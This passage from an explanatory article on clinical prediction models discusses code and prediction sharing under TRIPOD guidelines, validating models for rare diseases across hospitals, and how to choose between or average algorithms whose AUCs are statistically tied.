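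In the study described in *AI helps researchers investigate how thousands of medical studies share code* (Bwiza Gihana Deborah, 2026), the team used a language model to find statements about code in open-access papers that cited TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI. They then assessed hundreds of repositories for documentation, software requirements and terms of reuse. Human reviewers evaluated the language model's work. Researchers who cite a reporting guideline probably care more than average about transparency, so the code-sharing rate for all prediction studies could well be below 12%.

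The findings will inform TRIPOD-Code, a guideline on what researchers should share. According to the *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, the review comes before a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposed items over several rounds.

Saved predictions are at least as useful as code for comparing algorithms. The researchers in the invented study could publish a table of 4,000 rows, one for each patient in each repeat, giving the fold, the outcome and the four predicted risks. Readers could calculate every paired difference, apply whichever test they trust and draw decision curves. The table would contain no ages or laboratory values, so a hospital may be able to release it when it can't release the records, though it should still check the privacy risk.

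### Practical objections

Some diseases are too rare for any one hospital to see enough patients. With 15 events a year, a hospital would need about 20 years to collect the 305 events required to detect a gap of 0.02 under the earlier assumptions. Ten such hospitals would need about two years. Each could test the same fitted models with the same code and share only the paired gap and its standard error, so the results could be combined without pooling patient records.

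If even that is impossible, the ranking remains unknown, and rarity is a good reason to stop ranking rather than to accept weak evidence. A team with 40 events could choose one method in advance, such as penalised logistic regression, and use all its data to estimate how well that model works. Comparing four more algorithms would mostly increase the bias in the winner's score.

A hospital has to choose a model even if the data can't rank the candidates. It doesn't need a statistically significant difference to do so and can go by its best estimate of benefit and cost, as in the bus route example. In the invented study, the best estimate is that XGBoost finds one more readmission per 1,200 patients, so even a modest cost of installing and maintaining it could outweigh the benefit. Choosing a model this way still doesn't justify publishing a ranking.

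Researchers may also worry that journals prefer papers that name a best algorithm. Journals probably do, but they still published the swallowing and hypoxic hepatitis studies, which both kept logistic regression as their main model although XGBoost had the highest AUC, and the haematoma study, which stated that it could not have distinguished between its six classifiers. Such papers can lead with how well doctors can predict the outcome, or with which measurement improves prediction most. Their data often answer those questions better than they answer which algorithm is best. Some journals also offer registered reports, where they review the protocol and accept the paper before the results exist. Editors could help by asking for the paired interval whenever an abstract names a best algorithm.

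### Choosing among tied models

When the AUCs are too close to separate the algorithms, researchers can choose between them on other properties. They should rank these properties by importance before they see the results, because with four algorithms and four criteria, someone can usually find a reason to prefer any of the algorithms.

Calibration at the decision threshold is a sensible first criterion, since inaccurate risk estimates lead directly to wrong treatment. Recalibration can often repair a poor slope, so a model should rank lower on this criterion only if the problem remains when the recalibrated model is tested on other patients. The second criterion is cost, which includes the measurements the model needs, the software, and the work of refitting it when the hospital changes its laboratory equipment. If a model needs one more blood test per patient, its advantage over the alternatives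 should be large enough to justify that test.

Simplicity and ease of checking usually favour logistic regression, but a regression can be easy to check without being simple. Few doctors could say at a glance how age affects the prediction in a regression with 18 coefficients, 12 of them for splines. But the researchers can print the whole equation, another hospital can recalculate a patient's risk from it, and a programmer who enters albumin in the wrong units can trace the absurd result to one term. Finding the same mistake in 500 trees takes longer. If the candidates are still level, the stability of individual predictions under retraining is a reasonable tie-breaker.

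The hospital could also average the models instead of choosing one. Suppose two models each have an AUC of 0.782, and their scores are normally distributed with equal spread, with the events' mean 1.1 standard deviations above the non-events'. If the two scores have a correlation of ρ within each group, averaging them increases the separation to

1.1 / √((1 + ρ)/2)

With ρ = 0.8, the separation is 1.16 and the AUC rises to 0.794, but with ρ = 0.95 the AUC rises only to 0.785. Averaging therefore helps most when the models make different mistakes, and averaging two boosting programs would help little.

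The average of the two models' predicted risks is another candidate, so the protocol has to include it and test it on the same folds as the rest. It also needs its own calibration check, because averaging the risks of two well-calibrated models tends to make high risks too low and low risks too high. The hospital then has to maintain both models, which may cost more than a gain of 0.01 in AUC is worth. Whatever the AUC, having both models lets the software show the doctor when they disagree. If one gives a patient a risk of 4% and the other 18%, the doctor can see both figures and will know that the prediction for this patient depends heavily on the method.
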